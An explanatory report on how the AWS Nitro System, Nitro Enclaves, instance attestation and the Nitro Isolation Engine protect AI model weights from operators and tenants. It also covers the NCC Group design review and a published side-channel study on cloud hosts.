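# The AWS Nitro System and the Security of AI Model Weights

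## What is the Nitro System, and how does it keep Amazon's staff out of a server?

The AWS Nitro System is the hardware, firmware and virtualisation software underlying the servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes it as the platform for every EC2 server type launched since the start of 2018. Dedicated cards and chips handle most of the tasks that software performs on a conventional cloud server, and AWS says the design gives its employees no way to read what a customer is running.

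For companies that run AI models on Amazon's servers, as Anthropic does with Claude, that claim matters because a model's weights are very valuable. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. AWS has taken up the point in its marketing. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024) features a blog post in which the company called the security of model weights "paramount".

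A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or on their way across a network, but a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to compute with. While a model runs, its weights therefore sit unencrypted in the memory of a server, or of the accelerators attached to it (the chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium, that do most of the arithmetic). A model that serves the public runs around the clock, so its weights stay in memory continuously. On a conventional cloud server, the people who administer the physical machine can read its memory.

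### The privileged system that Nitro replaced

Cloud providers seldom rent out a whole physical server, or host. A program called a hypervisor divides the host into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. AWS calls each machine that a customer rents on EC2 an instance. According to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, an instance runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. The hypervisor intercepts only sensitive instructions, such as a write to the processor's control registers, and substitutes a permitted result.

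The hypervisor itself is a fairly simple program. Most of the code is in the software around it, which emulates network cards and disks for each instance and needs its own operating system. Early EC2 used Xen, an open-source hypervisor that runs this operating system in a privileged virtual machine called dom0. On EC2, dom0 ran a version of Amazon Linux. Anyone who could log in to dom0 with full rights controlled the host, including the memory of the instances running on it.

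AWS moved away from this arrangement at least as much for performance as for security. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, writes in All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* that Xen and the management work around it consumed as much as 30 percent of an instance's resources. AWS began designing a replacement in 2012, then moved dom0's duties onto separate hardware in stages. The C3 instance type of 2013 had the first offload card, which handled networking. For the C4 in 2014, AWS worked with the chip company Annapurna Labs to move storage traffic onto a card too. Amazon bought Annapurna in early 2015 for a reported $350 million (SiliconANGLE, 2021), and Annapurna still designs the Nitro hardware, along with Amazon's Graviton processors and Trainium accelerators.

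By the time AWS launched the C5 instance type in 2017, it had replaced every part and eliminated dom0. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes the replacement as a cut-down hypervisor derived from KVM, the Linux virtualisation module, and a set of cards that handle everything else. According to the timeline in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a talk by an AWS vice president (Wilson, 2026), AWS did not publish the whitepaper until 2022. AWS revised it in February 2024.

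### Cards, chip and hypervisor

A Nitro host is in effect two computers in one case. The main board carries the Intel, AMD or Graviton processors and the memory that customers' instances use. The host also has one or more Nitro Cards, each with its own processor and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, every component that interacts with anything outside the main board runs on these cards. The two sides share a power supply and communicate over PCIe, the high-speed bus that links a processor to its expansion cards.

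The main card is the Nitro Controller, the only gateway between the host and EC2's control plane, the services that carry out requests to create, change or delete a customer's resources. The Controller authenticates and logs every call it receives, and each control-plane service may call only the operations its job requires. Other cards handle networking, local disks and the Elastic Block Store (EBS), Amazon's network-attached storage. Customer data passes through these cards, which encrypt it on its way out. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' volatile memory, where neither Amazon's operators (the employees who maintain the servers) nor code on the main processors can access them. A customer who does not want even the cards to handle readable data can encrypt it first in the instance's operating system.

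The Controller directs the Nitro Security Chip, which sits on the main board. The chip intercepts every attempt to write to the board's permanent storage, where the firmware is kept, and controls the pins that hold the main processors in reset. Intercepting writes matters most when a customer rents a whole "bare metal" machine with no hypervisor on it. Without the chip, such a customer could install altered firmware that would still be there for the next customer.

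The Nitro Hypervisor divides up processor cores and memory, starts and stops instances on the Controller's command, and assigns devices to them, including accelerators. AWS removed nearly everything else. The hypervisor has no networking software, no general-purpose file system, no drivers for peripheral devices and no shell, the program into which an administrator types commands. According to Wilson, it also lacks SSH, the standard tool for remote login, and interactive debugging. Administrators therefore cannot log in to a Nitro host as they could log in to dom0 on a Xen host. An attacker who broke into the hypervisor through a bug would also find few tools there and no network connection for sending data out.

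The hypervisor still separates instances from one another, so customers depend on it being correct. Two design choices reduce what a mistake could expose. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that the hypervisor's address space leaves out the memory allocated to customers, so a leak from the hypervisor does not automatically expose customer data. The hypervisor also reserves cores and memory for one instance at a time. A c5.4xlarge instance, for example, gets eight physical cores and 32 GiB of memory that no other customer uses while it runs. The cheap "burstable" types are an exception because their instances can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the previous instance's traces at each switch. On the newest Graviton5 machines, a separate component with machine-checked proofs now enforces the separation, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

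### From power-on to a trusted host

None of these omissions would help if someone could start the server with different software. Nitro guards against that with a secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next before handing over control. All the later checks depend on the first component in the chain, called the root of trust, being trustworthy. The whitepaper identifies the Nitro Controller as the root of trust and says the Security Chip extends the Controller's authority to the main board. Short summaries of Nitro, including Vogels's and Wilson's, tend to be less specific and assign the role to the Security Chip.

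When a host powers on, the Controller's processor starts from code that the manufacturer permanently built into the chip. This code measures and verifies the first stage of firmware, and the check then repeats for later stages. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that protects keys, releases the keys needed to continue only if nothing has changed. Those keys unlock further keys, which decrypt the data for the next part of the start-up. If anything has changed, that data stays encrypted and the host goes out of service before it can run any customer's work.

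The Security Chip holds the main processors in reset while the Controller starts up and then verifies the main board's firmware. Only after that check does the Controller instruct the Security Chip to release the processors. On hosts that use a hypervisor, the Controller next supplies a known-good, cryptographically signed copy of the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive. It presents this copy to the main board as a read-only boot disk, so software running there cannot alter the original.

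AWS can later replace the firmware on the cards and the entire hypervisor while customers' instances keep running. Both kinds of update use signed packages.

### Attaching a storage volume

AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes how the whole machine handles a customer's routine request to attach an encrypted EBS volume to a running instance. The volume could hold any data, including model weights.

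1. The customer sends an AttachVolume request. AWS checks that the identity behind it has permission, then passes the request to several small services in the EC2 and EBS control planes. Each of them can call only part of the Nitro Controller's interface.
2. The EC2 control plane reserves a virtual drive on the host's Nitro Card for EBS. The EBS control plane supplies the network details of the storage servers and an encrypted copy of the data key, which unlocks the volume's contents. Only the AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which holds encryption keys and releases or uses them under set conditions, can decrypt that copy.
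3. The EBS control plane sends the encrypted data key to KMS, together with a public key that identifies this one host. KMS decrypts the data key only if the customer also has permission to use the KMS key that protects it, and has authorised that use recently. The Nitro System has no standing right to call on a customer's keys.
4. KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with the host's public key, and sends it to the Nitro Controller over a connection that is itself encrypted.
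5. The Nitro Card on that host, which alone has the matching private key, recovers the data key. It keeps the key in volatile memory for as long as the volume stays attached.
6. The Controller instructs the hypervisor to assign the virtual drive to the right instance. The hypervisor then signals to the instance that a new drive has appeared, much as if someone had plugged in a disk.

From then on, the card encrypts every block before it leaves the host and decrypts every block that comes back. The hypervisor only connects the device and never receives the data key. No employee handles the key. But once the instance reads its weights from the volume, they are in the host's memory in readable form, and their safety depends on who can reach that memory.

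The sequence also illustrates the rule in AWS's *Passive communications design* that commands travel only inward. The control plane calls the Controller, and the Controller calls the hypervisor. Each replies to the commands it receives but never starts a connection in the other direction. The control plane even collects a host's performance figures and logs by polling the Controller, although it would be simpler for the host to send them. Since neither the Controller nor the hypervisor has a legitimate reason to start an outward connection, AWS can treat any attempt as a sign of a firmware fault or a break-in, block it and raise an alarm.

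The rule applies only to the management side of the host. An instance can open any connection allowed by its tenant, the account that rents the instance and controls what runs in it. A thief who got into the instance could send weights out over such a connection without triggering the passive-communication alarms.

### What operators can and cannot do

AWS's central claim in the whitepaper is that no mechanism exists for any system or person to log in to a Nitro host, access the memory of an instance, or access customer data on encrypted storage, whether local or on EBS. This includes operators with the highest privileges. Liguori reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired to review the design, found no gaps in it that would undermine AWS's claims.

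Operators still have to maintain the machines, which they do through a limited set of administrative APIs, or fixed commands that the host accepts. According to AWS, these include commands for launching and terminating instances, attaching devices and collecting measurements. Every call requires authentication and authorisation and is logged. None of the commands returns a customer's data. An operator with the right permissions could presumably interrupt a model by stopping its instance, but has no command for copying the instance's memory.

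EC2's hibernation feature copies an instance's memory to storage so that the instance can resume later. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, dedicated agents make this copy and encrypt the memory end to end, so operators cannot read the copy.

The hypervisor has no command for reading memory today, but that would offer little protection if an operator could install a new version that had one. Liguori says that hosts run only tested and signed software, installed by an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can put code on a host directly. The claim that staff are kept out depends on Amazon's signing and deployment process as much as on the absence of a login.

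AWS accepts that subtle faults are harder to diagnose under this design, which makes its claim to have locked out its own staff somewhat easier to believe. When such a fault appears on a production host, AWS engineers cannot log in to investigate. They have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware.

The restrictions apply only to Amazon's staff. Anyone the AI company allows to log in to its instance with full rights can still read the weights there. AWS offers two more tools to guard against this. Nitro Enclaves are sealed virtual machines split off from an instance, and NitroTPM can prove what software an instance has started.

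### Encrypted memory

Someone with physical access to a server could try to read its data without a login, either by tapping the connection between processor and memory or by removing the memory modules and reading them elsewhere. AWS's first defence is building security. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, and AWS logs and audits their visits.

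The second defence is memory encryption, in which the processor encrypts data as it writes to memory and decrypts it as it reads. Its availability depends on the processor, as AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* sets out:

| Host processor | Memory encryption | Example instance types |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Graviton2 and later | Always on | M6g, C6g |
| Intel Xeon, third generation (Ice Lake) and fourth (Sapphire Rapids) | Always on, through Intel Total Memory Encryption | M6i, M7i |
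| AMD EPYC, third generation (Milan) and fourth (Genoa) | Always on, through AMD Secure Memory Encryption | M6a, M7a |
| Some AMD-based types | AMD SEV-SNP, with a separate key for each instance | Varies |

Graviton hosts generate the keys internally. The keys never leave the machine, and they are lost when it restarts or loses power. Older Nitro hosts, including the original Intel-based C5, predate these protections.

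Memory encryption makes it harder for a thief to read memory with a physical probe. It does much less against hostile software that already has access to the memory through the processor, because the processor decrypts whatever it reads. The table covers the memory of host processors, but a large AI model keeps most of its weights in the accelerators' own memory while it runs. AWS says no operator has a mechanism to reach data that customers send to a GPU or other AI chip, but this is a weaker assurance against physical theft than encryption would be.

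### The promise in the contract

In May 2023 AWS (2023) announced that it had written the restrictions into its Service Terms, which apply to every customer. The wording has not changed since, and is now section 96 of the version last updated on May 11, 2026. It states that AWS's staff have "no technical means or APIs" for reading, copying, extracting or changing a customer's content on a Nitro instance or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to one. AWS also promises in this section that access to the administrative APIs always requires authentication and authorisation, and is always logged.

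The contractual promise in section 96 is narrower than the whitepaper's claim. It covers only AWS personnel, while the whitepaper's claim covers any system or person. It also applies only to the instance and its encrypted volumes, so it doesn't cover a copy of the weights in another Amazon service, such as the S3 file store. The section consists of three descriptive sentences and provides no remedy of its own for a customer who finds that one of them is false.

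## How can model weights be sealed on Nitro servers?

Nitro's base design keeps out only Amazon's staff, so an intruder who steals the credentials of a tenant's administrator can read the weights on the instance. Any malicious library running with the administrator's rights can read them too.

AWS took up this gap in April 2024 in *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, the post that called the security of weights "paramount". The engineers Anthony Liguori and Colm MacCárthaigh, who wrote it, set out three principles for AI infrastructure:

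- The infrastructure operator must have no ability to access customers' AI data, including model weights.
- Customers must be able to load weights into the hardware while keeping them out of reach of their own users and software.
- Communication between accelerators must be protected, with encryption on every link that someone could reach from outside.

Liguori and MacCárthaigh considered the isolation from operators complete because Nitro already provided it. They recommended combining Nitro Enclaves with KMS to isolate weights from the customer's own staff. The encrypted links depended on hardware that AWS had not yet released.

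### Nitro Enclaves

An enclave is a small virtual machine that a tenant splits off from an instance it already rents, known as the parent. The Nitro Hypervisor takes some of the parent's processor cores and memory and assigns them to the enclave, which runs its own operating system kernel. The hypervisor isolates the enclave from the parent the same way it isolates customers from each other. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, even the parent's root user, the account with unlimited rights, cannot access the enclave's memory. AWS introduced enclaves in 2020, and one parent can have up to four.

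An enclave has no permanent storage, no remote login and no network connection. Its only link to the outside is a local channel to the parent. If software in the enclave needs a file from Amazon's S3 storage or a key from KMS, the parent must relay the request and the reply. The parent's administrators can therefore block this traffic, but they can't read it if it is encrypted.

The enclave still needs a key to decrypt the weights. The developer cannot build the key into the enclave's software image, because anyone with a copy of the image could extract it. So the key has to arrive after the enclave starts, and whoever supplies it can use attestation to tell the real enclave from an altered one.

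Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different number. The tool that builds an enclave image also outputs the image's hashes. When the enclave starts, the hypervisor computes the same hashes from the software it has loaded. Software inside the enclave can then request an attestation document, which contains these hashes and the hypervisor's signature.

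AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements. One covers the whole image, one the kernel, and one the application. The other three identify the parent instance, the access role the tenant assigned to it, and the certificate that signed the image. The attestation document of an enclave started in debug mode shows zeroes for all six, so a debugging copy cannot pass as the production version.

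### Releasing the key

Suppose a developer wants to run a small language model in an enclave. Following the procedure that AWS documents for secret data in general, the weights would go through these steps:

1. The developer creates a key in KMS and uses it to generate a data key. KMS returns the data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted. The developer encrypts the weights with the readable copy, deletes that copy, and uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to S3.
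2. The developer builds an enclave image that contains the model-serving software but no weights. The image's measurements go into the KMS key's policy, as a condition for any decryption.
3. The parent instance starts the enclave, and the hypervisor measures the image.
4. Software in the enclave creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation document. The hypervisor puts the public key in the document beside the measurements and signs the whole.
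5. The enclave obtains the encrypted files through the parent. It sends the encrypted data key to KMS, with the attestation document attached.
6. KMS validates the document and compares its measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. The parent passes on this reply but cannot read it.
7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

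If an employee changes one file in the serving software so that it copies the weights out to the parent, the image's hash changes. The altered enclave can still start, and the hypervisor will sign an attestation document for it, but the measurement in that document no longer matches the policy. KMS denies the request, and the weights stay encrypted. A request without an attestation document also fails.

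This works only if the key policy allows no other way to decrypt the weights. AWS warns that the default policy on a new KMS key gives the account that owns the key full access, including the right to decrypt, so an administrator could decrypt the weights outside any enclave. AWS suggests removing decryption from the account's general rights, but an administrator who can still edit the policy could restore it. A developer who wants to prevent its own administrators from decrypting the weights therefore has to restrict changes to the policy too. It also has to guard or delete the original unencrypted weights, because sealing protects only the encrypted copy.

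### Attestation for whole instances

The enclaves that Liguori and MacCárthaigh described in 2024 ran only on the CPU, which they acknowledged was a limit for larger models. Serving a frontier model takes many accelerators working together, so a CPU-only enclave is of little use for it. Enclaves still had no GPU access in December 2025, when AWS engineer Alex Graf explained the options in a conference talk (in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcripts).

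AWS brought attestation to EC2 instances rather than adding accelerators, networking and storage to enclaves. William Yap, the product manager responsible, said in another talk from Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* series that enclaves with those additions would have started to look like ordinary instances. AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation on September 23, 2025. Before then, customers could configure an instance that their own administrators could not access, but they could not verify that a particular instance had that configuration.

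Instance attestation has two main parts, NitroTPM and Attestable AMIs. NitroTPM, which dates from 2022, is a virtual trusted platform module that the Nitro System attaches to an instance. It records what software starts on the instance, roughly as the physical TPM does for the host. An Attestable AMI is an Amazon Machine Image, the disk image from which an instance starts, whose build process also produces reference measurements. A developer can put these measurements into a KMS key policy, as with an enclave.

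A single measurement can cover an instance's full operating system, which has thousands of files. As Graf explained, the build process hashes the entire file system and writes the hash into the kernel's command line, the settings that the kernel receives when it starts. It then packs the kernel, its start-up files and the command line into one boot file. When the instance starts, NitroTPM records the hash of that boot file in a register called PCR4.

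If someone changes one file and rebuilds the image, the file-system hash changes. That changes the kernel command line, which changes the boot file and therefore PCR4, so KMS withholds the key. If someone instead alters the file on the disk without changing the boot file, PCR4 is still correct, but the kernel detects the mismatch when it checks the disk against the hash in its command line.

Every legitimate software update changes PCR4 too, so the developer then has to update the key policy. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes an alternative that uses another register, PCR7, to check which certificate signed the boot file. The policy can then stay the same across versions, but an old image with a known flaw will also pass until the developer replaces the certificate.

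Graf and a colleague demonstrated the method with Mistral 7B, an open model whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes in their version. They treated the weights as a company's secret and supposed that a customer wanted to run the model in its own AWS account to avoid sending out confidential prompts. The company encrypted the weights and set its KMS key to release them only to an approved image. That image ran on a G5 instance with an Nvidia GPU and had no login tools, so the customer could use the model but not copy it. The software also added a hash of the weights to a spare register, which let the customer confirm which model was answering.

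### What a measurement leaves out

An attestation document identifies the software on a machine but does not establish that the software is safe. An image that includes a remote login server will pass if its measurements are in the key policy. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to remove all interactive access, include only trusted code, make storage read-only, set up a firewall inside the instance and accept only authenticated, logged API calls. AWS also supplies a sample image that follows much of this advice. AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* shows that the image omits the SSH server and the agent for Amazon's own remote-management service, disables the serial console, and removes the program that runs start-up scripts supplied by an administrator.

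The measurements also describe the instance as it was when it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a lasting change to the software will show up after the next restart, and the instance can then no longer obtain its key. But an attacker who exploits a bug in a running model server may not need to change anything on disk, because the weights are already decrypted in memory and the earlier attestation remains valid.

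The registers PCR0 and PCR1 would normally record the earliest start-up code, which AWS controls on these instances. AWS instead keeps both constant so that it can update the code without breaking customers' key policies. A customer therefore cannot tell from the document whether that code has changed.

### Which accelerators support it

AWS promised in April 2024 that customers would be able to decrypt weights and load them into an accelerator, isolated from their own staff, after KMS had verified the application. It planned to offer this on Trainium2 and on instances with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Instance attestation requires NitroTPM, so the list of compatible machines in AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* shows how much of the plan it has carried out. As of July 2026, the list was as follows for the main accelerators:

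| Accelerator | Instance types | On the NitroTPM list |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Trn2, Trn2u | Yes |
| Trainium3 | Trn3 | No |
| Nvidia Hopper | P5, P5e, P5en | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | P6e-GB300 | No |
| Smaller Nvidia GPUs | G4dn, G5, G6, G7 and variants | Yes |

AWS has therefore delivered sealed key release on both of the platforms it named. Two newer machines, Trn3 and P6e-GB300, are missing from the list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported their launch in December 2025. Going by this list, a developer that moved its models to either one would lose the ability to seal weights in this way.

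The promise of encrypted links is harder to assess. A large model is spread over many accelerators, which exchange data constantly while it runs. AWS encrypts traffic between servers on its Elastic Fabric Adapter network, and the 2024 post described Trainium2 and Blackwell as offering secure communication between devices. But AWS does not appear to have confirmed that the direct links between accelerators are now encrypted. The announcement of instance attestation covers only the verification of software and the release of keys. Yap described the accelerators as lying within the protected boundary of the instance, but that claim is about access through software, and someone with a physical probe could read data from an unencrypted link directly.

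### When Amazon is the tenant

Many customers use Claude and other models through Amazon Bedrock, which hosts the models and answers requests so that customers don't have to rent servers. The instances behind it run in an account that Bedrock owns. Model suppliers have no access to this account, so they cannot read customers' prompts.

Amazon is then both the operator of the host and the tenant of the instance. The Nitro System still stops an EC2 operator from reading the weights through the host. It would not stop a member of the Bedrock team who had permission to log in to the instance, because the hypervisor treats that person as the tenant's administrator. Under its general rules, AWS limits such staff to the systems they need, for as long as they need them, and logs their access. These rules make misuse less likely and easier to detect, but staff with permission can still log in.

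Mantle, a new inference engine for Bedrock that AWS announced in December 2025, is meant to remove it. Liguori, its lead engineer, describes the design in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Mantle has no SSH, Session Manager (AWS's own remote-access tool) or serial console, so staff can't log in. They manage it through automation and a restricted set of APIs. Every update to the inference software must be signed, and the system verifies the signature before deployment. Mantle also uses EC2 instance attestation, and NitroTPM provides signed measurements for the services that handle model weights and run inference.

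Mantle had become the standard engine by August 2026. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that both Bedrock endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests, run on Mantle, and that the design therefore covers every Bedrock model.

Liguori says that no AWS operator can access prompts or completions, but about weights he says only that attestation backs the services that handle them. He does not explain who sets the policy on the keys that unlock the weights, or whether a company such as Anthropic can check the measurements itself. Amazon writes the software and approves its updates, so a model's owner presumably has to trust Amazon's internal reviews to catch a change that would expose the weights.

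A developer that rents instances directly has more control. Amazon built up its Trainium2 capacity both for Bedrock and for Anthropic's own training and inference, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. On the instances it rents, Anthropic can choose the software image, write the key policy and verify the attestation documents itself, and the Bedrock team has no role. Anthropic is then responsible for keeping out its own staff. That is probably easier for inference, where the software can stay fixed for a while, than for training, where researchers change the code often and each new image needs approval before it can receive a key.

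## Who has checked the design, and what did they find?

Almost everything publicly known about the Nitro System comes from AWS, which designed it and sells access to it. Customers can't physically inspect the hosts. The main outside examination of the claim that operators have no access is a review that AWS commissioned from NCC Group, a British consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) is dated April 11, 2023, and was released on May 3.

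### The NCC Group review

AWS asked NCC to examine seven claims about its production hosts. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven:

| AWS's claim | What the reviewers found in the design |
|---|---|
| No employee can log in to a host. | Hosts have no interface for running arbitrary commands, and staff have no way to add one, even in an emergency. |
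| No administrative API can access customer content on a host. | No API reads content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection. |
| No employee can access customer content on a host's own drives or on encrypted EBS volumes. | The drives and volumes hold only encrypted data, and no API gets around that. Customers can still choose to leave EBS volumes unencrypted. |
| No employee can access encrypted data on the network. | Employees cannot obtain the keys or switch off the encryption. |
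| Administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation. | Each call needs a token that expires quickly and works only for the resources it names. |
| AWS always logs the use of these APIs. | A dedicated log records every call, including failed ones, and AWS monitors it continuously for unusual patterns. |
| Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly. | Integrity checks start at manufacture, and several people must approve a change. |

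The seven claims do not include the broader one that nobody can read an instance's memory, which AWS makes elsewhere, including in the post where Liguori announced NCC's findings. Together, though, they come close to implying it. If employees cannot log in, have no command that returns customer content and cannot install a new command, they have no obvious way to read the memory.

The first two claims depend on the seventh. Redford and Kuan concluded on the seventh that AWS's development and approval procedures would stop even a malicious insider with the access of an operator or a Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions. They reasoned partly that AWS employees have no work reason to see customer data and that the company's business would suffer if they did. This argument from incentives is plausible for most customers' data but less reassuring for the weights of a frontier model,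 since a rival company or a government might pay or pressure an insider to copy them.

Redford and Kuan also considered what an authorised operator who turned hostile could do. Operators have no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls, and they cannot apply a one-off patch to a single machine or move a customer's data to another environment. Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so the reviewers compared the worst damage to a small hardware failure, in which customers lose some servers for a while. AWS's internal red team, which simulates attacks, regularly tests whether a person responds to suspicious calls.

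### How NCC reached its findings

The consultants spent several weeks on discussion and analysis, with planning and further review spread over several months. They interviewed experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and viewed some material through screen sharing. AWS let them read internal design documents on an AWS system but did not let them take copies. Parts of the document on the pipeline that deploys Nitro software were redacted, although the seventh claim depends on that pipeline.

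NCC did not examine in depth how AWS had implemented any component, and it ran no tests. Redford and Kuan write that NCC cannot vouch that what AWS told it is accurate or that the finished system follows the design. For example, when they report that hosts have no login mechanism, they mean that the design has none. They did not check this against the hypervisor's code or by attacking a host.

NCC also did not assess the Nitro Hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards or the software on them, and it made no general assessment of the EC2 control plane. It either excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware or deferred them to a separate study.

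The findings describe the system as AWS presented it in late 2022 and early 2023. NCC gave no assurance about later technical changes, or about departures from policy that AWS might choose or be compelled to make. AWS has since introduced instance attestation, several generations of AI servers and a new component inside the hypervisor. AWS still cites the review as current support. In slides from June 2026, Wilson says that NCC "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", but NCC affirmed seven claims, and only at the level of design.

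The review is still some evidence that the design is sound, because professional reviewers with long access to the engineers looked for a way around the restrictions and found no gap in the design. But they would have missed a bug in the code, or a server that AWS had built differently from the design.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since produced evidence about the code of one small part of the system, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 with Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor.

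On earlier hosts, the Nitro Hypervisor both separates instances and handles device drivers and AWS-specific features. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, combining these jobs made the hypervisor much harder to prove correct, and AWS had not originally designed it with proof in mind. The engineers therefore moved the separation into a new program that does nothing else. They followed an idea that the computer scientist John Rushby named the "separation kernel" in 1981, in which one component decides what should happen and a much smaller one enforces the boundaries.

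*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into locations in physical memory. The hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to give it and when to run it, but it no longer has the privileges to carry out those decisions alone. For any operation that touches a virtual machine's memory, processor registers or devices, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting.

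This protects instances from the hypervisor as well as from each other. A bug in the hypervisor's scheduling code, for instance, should no longer expose a customer's data. The change also makes it harder to read memory with an altered hypervisor. But AWS presumably signs and deploys the engine through the same kind of process as its other host software, so customers still have to trust that process.

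### What the proofs establish

AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Engineers then wrote a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the engine should do, and proved that the code meets it. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Unlike testing, which covers only selected cases, the proof covers every case the specification describes.

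The model and proofs are long for such a small program. Mulligan put them at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and by June 2026 they had grown to about 330,000. Amazon Science compares their scale to that of seL4, the first project to show that engineers could verify a realistic operating-system kernel. To keep the task manageable, the team restricted itself to a subset of Rust without the language's more advanced features.

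AWS has proved several properties of the engine:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what the specification describes and changes nothing else. If a running virtual processor asks to be switched on, for example, the engine returns an "already on" error and leaves the rest of the system as it was.
- **Memory safety.** The engine never reads or writes outside the memory an operation is supposed to use. Attackers often exploit mistakes of this kind, such as buffer overflows, to take over software.
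- **No runtime errors.** The engine never stops because of a value that the code failed to handle. Every verified operation also finishes.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine leaves the private data of the others unchanged.
- **Confidentiality.** An observer outside a virtual machine cannot learn its private data by watching what the engine does.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these to state exactly, because information can leak without anyone reading it directly. AWS uses a condition known as noninterference. Suppose that two states of the system, $s_1$ and $s_2$, look identical to an observer, though they may contain different secrets. After the engine performs the same step on each, the results must still look identical:

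$$s_1 \sim s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s_1) \sim \mathrm{step}(s_2)$$

Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two simple machines, each with a public register and a private one. An observer sees only the public registers, which match. A program then sets each machine's public register to 1 if its private register has a certain value. If the private registers differ, the public ones can now differ too, so the observer can learn something about the private values. The proof rules out such steps in the operations it covers, except where the specification permits a virtual machine to release information.

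### What the proofs assume and leave out

The proofs apply only to the engine, and so far only to part of it, although Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report in a 2026 conference abstract that the proofs cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility functions and some of the handling of memory faults. The team has yet to extend them to PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes hardware signals to virtual machines. The PCI gap matters for AI because accelerators are usually PCI devices.

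The proofs also rest on assumptions, including a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The team reasoned about Rust source code, which the compiler translates into the instructions the processor runs. A mistake in translation could introduce a flaw that the source does not have. If the processor fails to enforce the memory boundaries that the engine sets, the proofs give no protection.

Because software checks each step, a false proof is much less likely than a specification that omits something important. Outsiders cannot yet fully judge whether the specification has such gaps. AWS has released its proof tools as open source, but in June 2026 it was still only planning to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

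None of this yet applies to the servers that run large AI models. Saidi says the engine is available on all Graviton5-based instances, and the first two types, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines. AWS has not announced the engine for its Nvidia or Trainium servers. Wilson's slides make this less clear by describing the engine's whitepaper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads".

Wilson says AWS had already used formal methods on Nitro to prove properties of early boot firmware and of the part of the Nitro Controller that receives API calls. Those proofs concern how a host starts and receives commands, so they are more directly relevant to operator access than the engine's proofs are.

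### An attack from a neighbouring instance

A proof that assumes correct hardware cannot rule out leaks that the processor causes. Since 2018 researchers have found many flaws that cause such leaks, called transient execution vulnerabilities. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need the result. They discard the results they don't need, but the work leaves traces from which another program on the same chip can sometimes recover data. Cloud customers often share a chip with strangers, so one customer could try to read another's data this way.

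*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, tested whether such attacks would work on a busy commercial cloud, which many engineers doubted. The researchers combined two old weaknesses that the industry considered harmless or already fixed into an attack they called L1TF Reloaded. With permission from AWS and Google, they rented virtual machines on both clouds like any other customer, and attacked only their own machines on hosts that nobody else was using. The companies gave them no inside information about the hypervisors, but confirmed that shared hosts run the same hardware and software.

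On Google Cloud, the researchers extracted the private key of a web server running in another virtual machine. The whole attack took 15 hours on average under noisy conditions. On AWS C5 instances, they obtained data belonging to the host but none from inside another virtual machine. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) adds that the researchers could identify which other virtual machines the host was running there, but not list the programs inside them. They judged that the attack weakened AWS's security without putting customer data at direct risk.

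The difference arose because the Nitro Hypervisor's address space leaves out customers' memory, and the attack could reach only memory in that address space. The researchers encountered this limit during their experiments, and AWS then confirmed it. Their result is good evidence that the defence exists on real servers and works under attack, which NCC's review of documents could not show.

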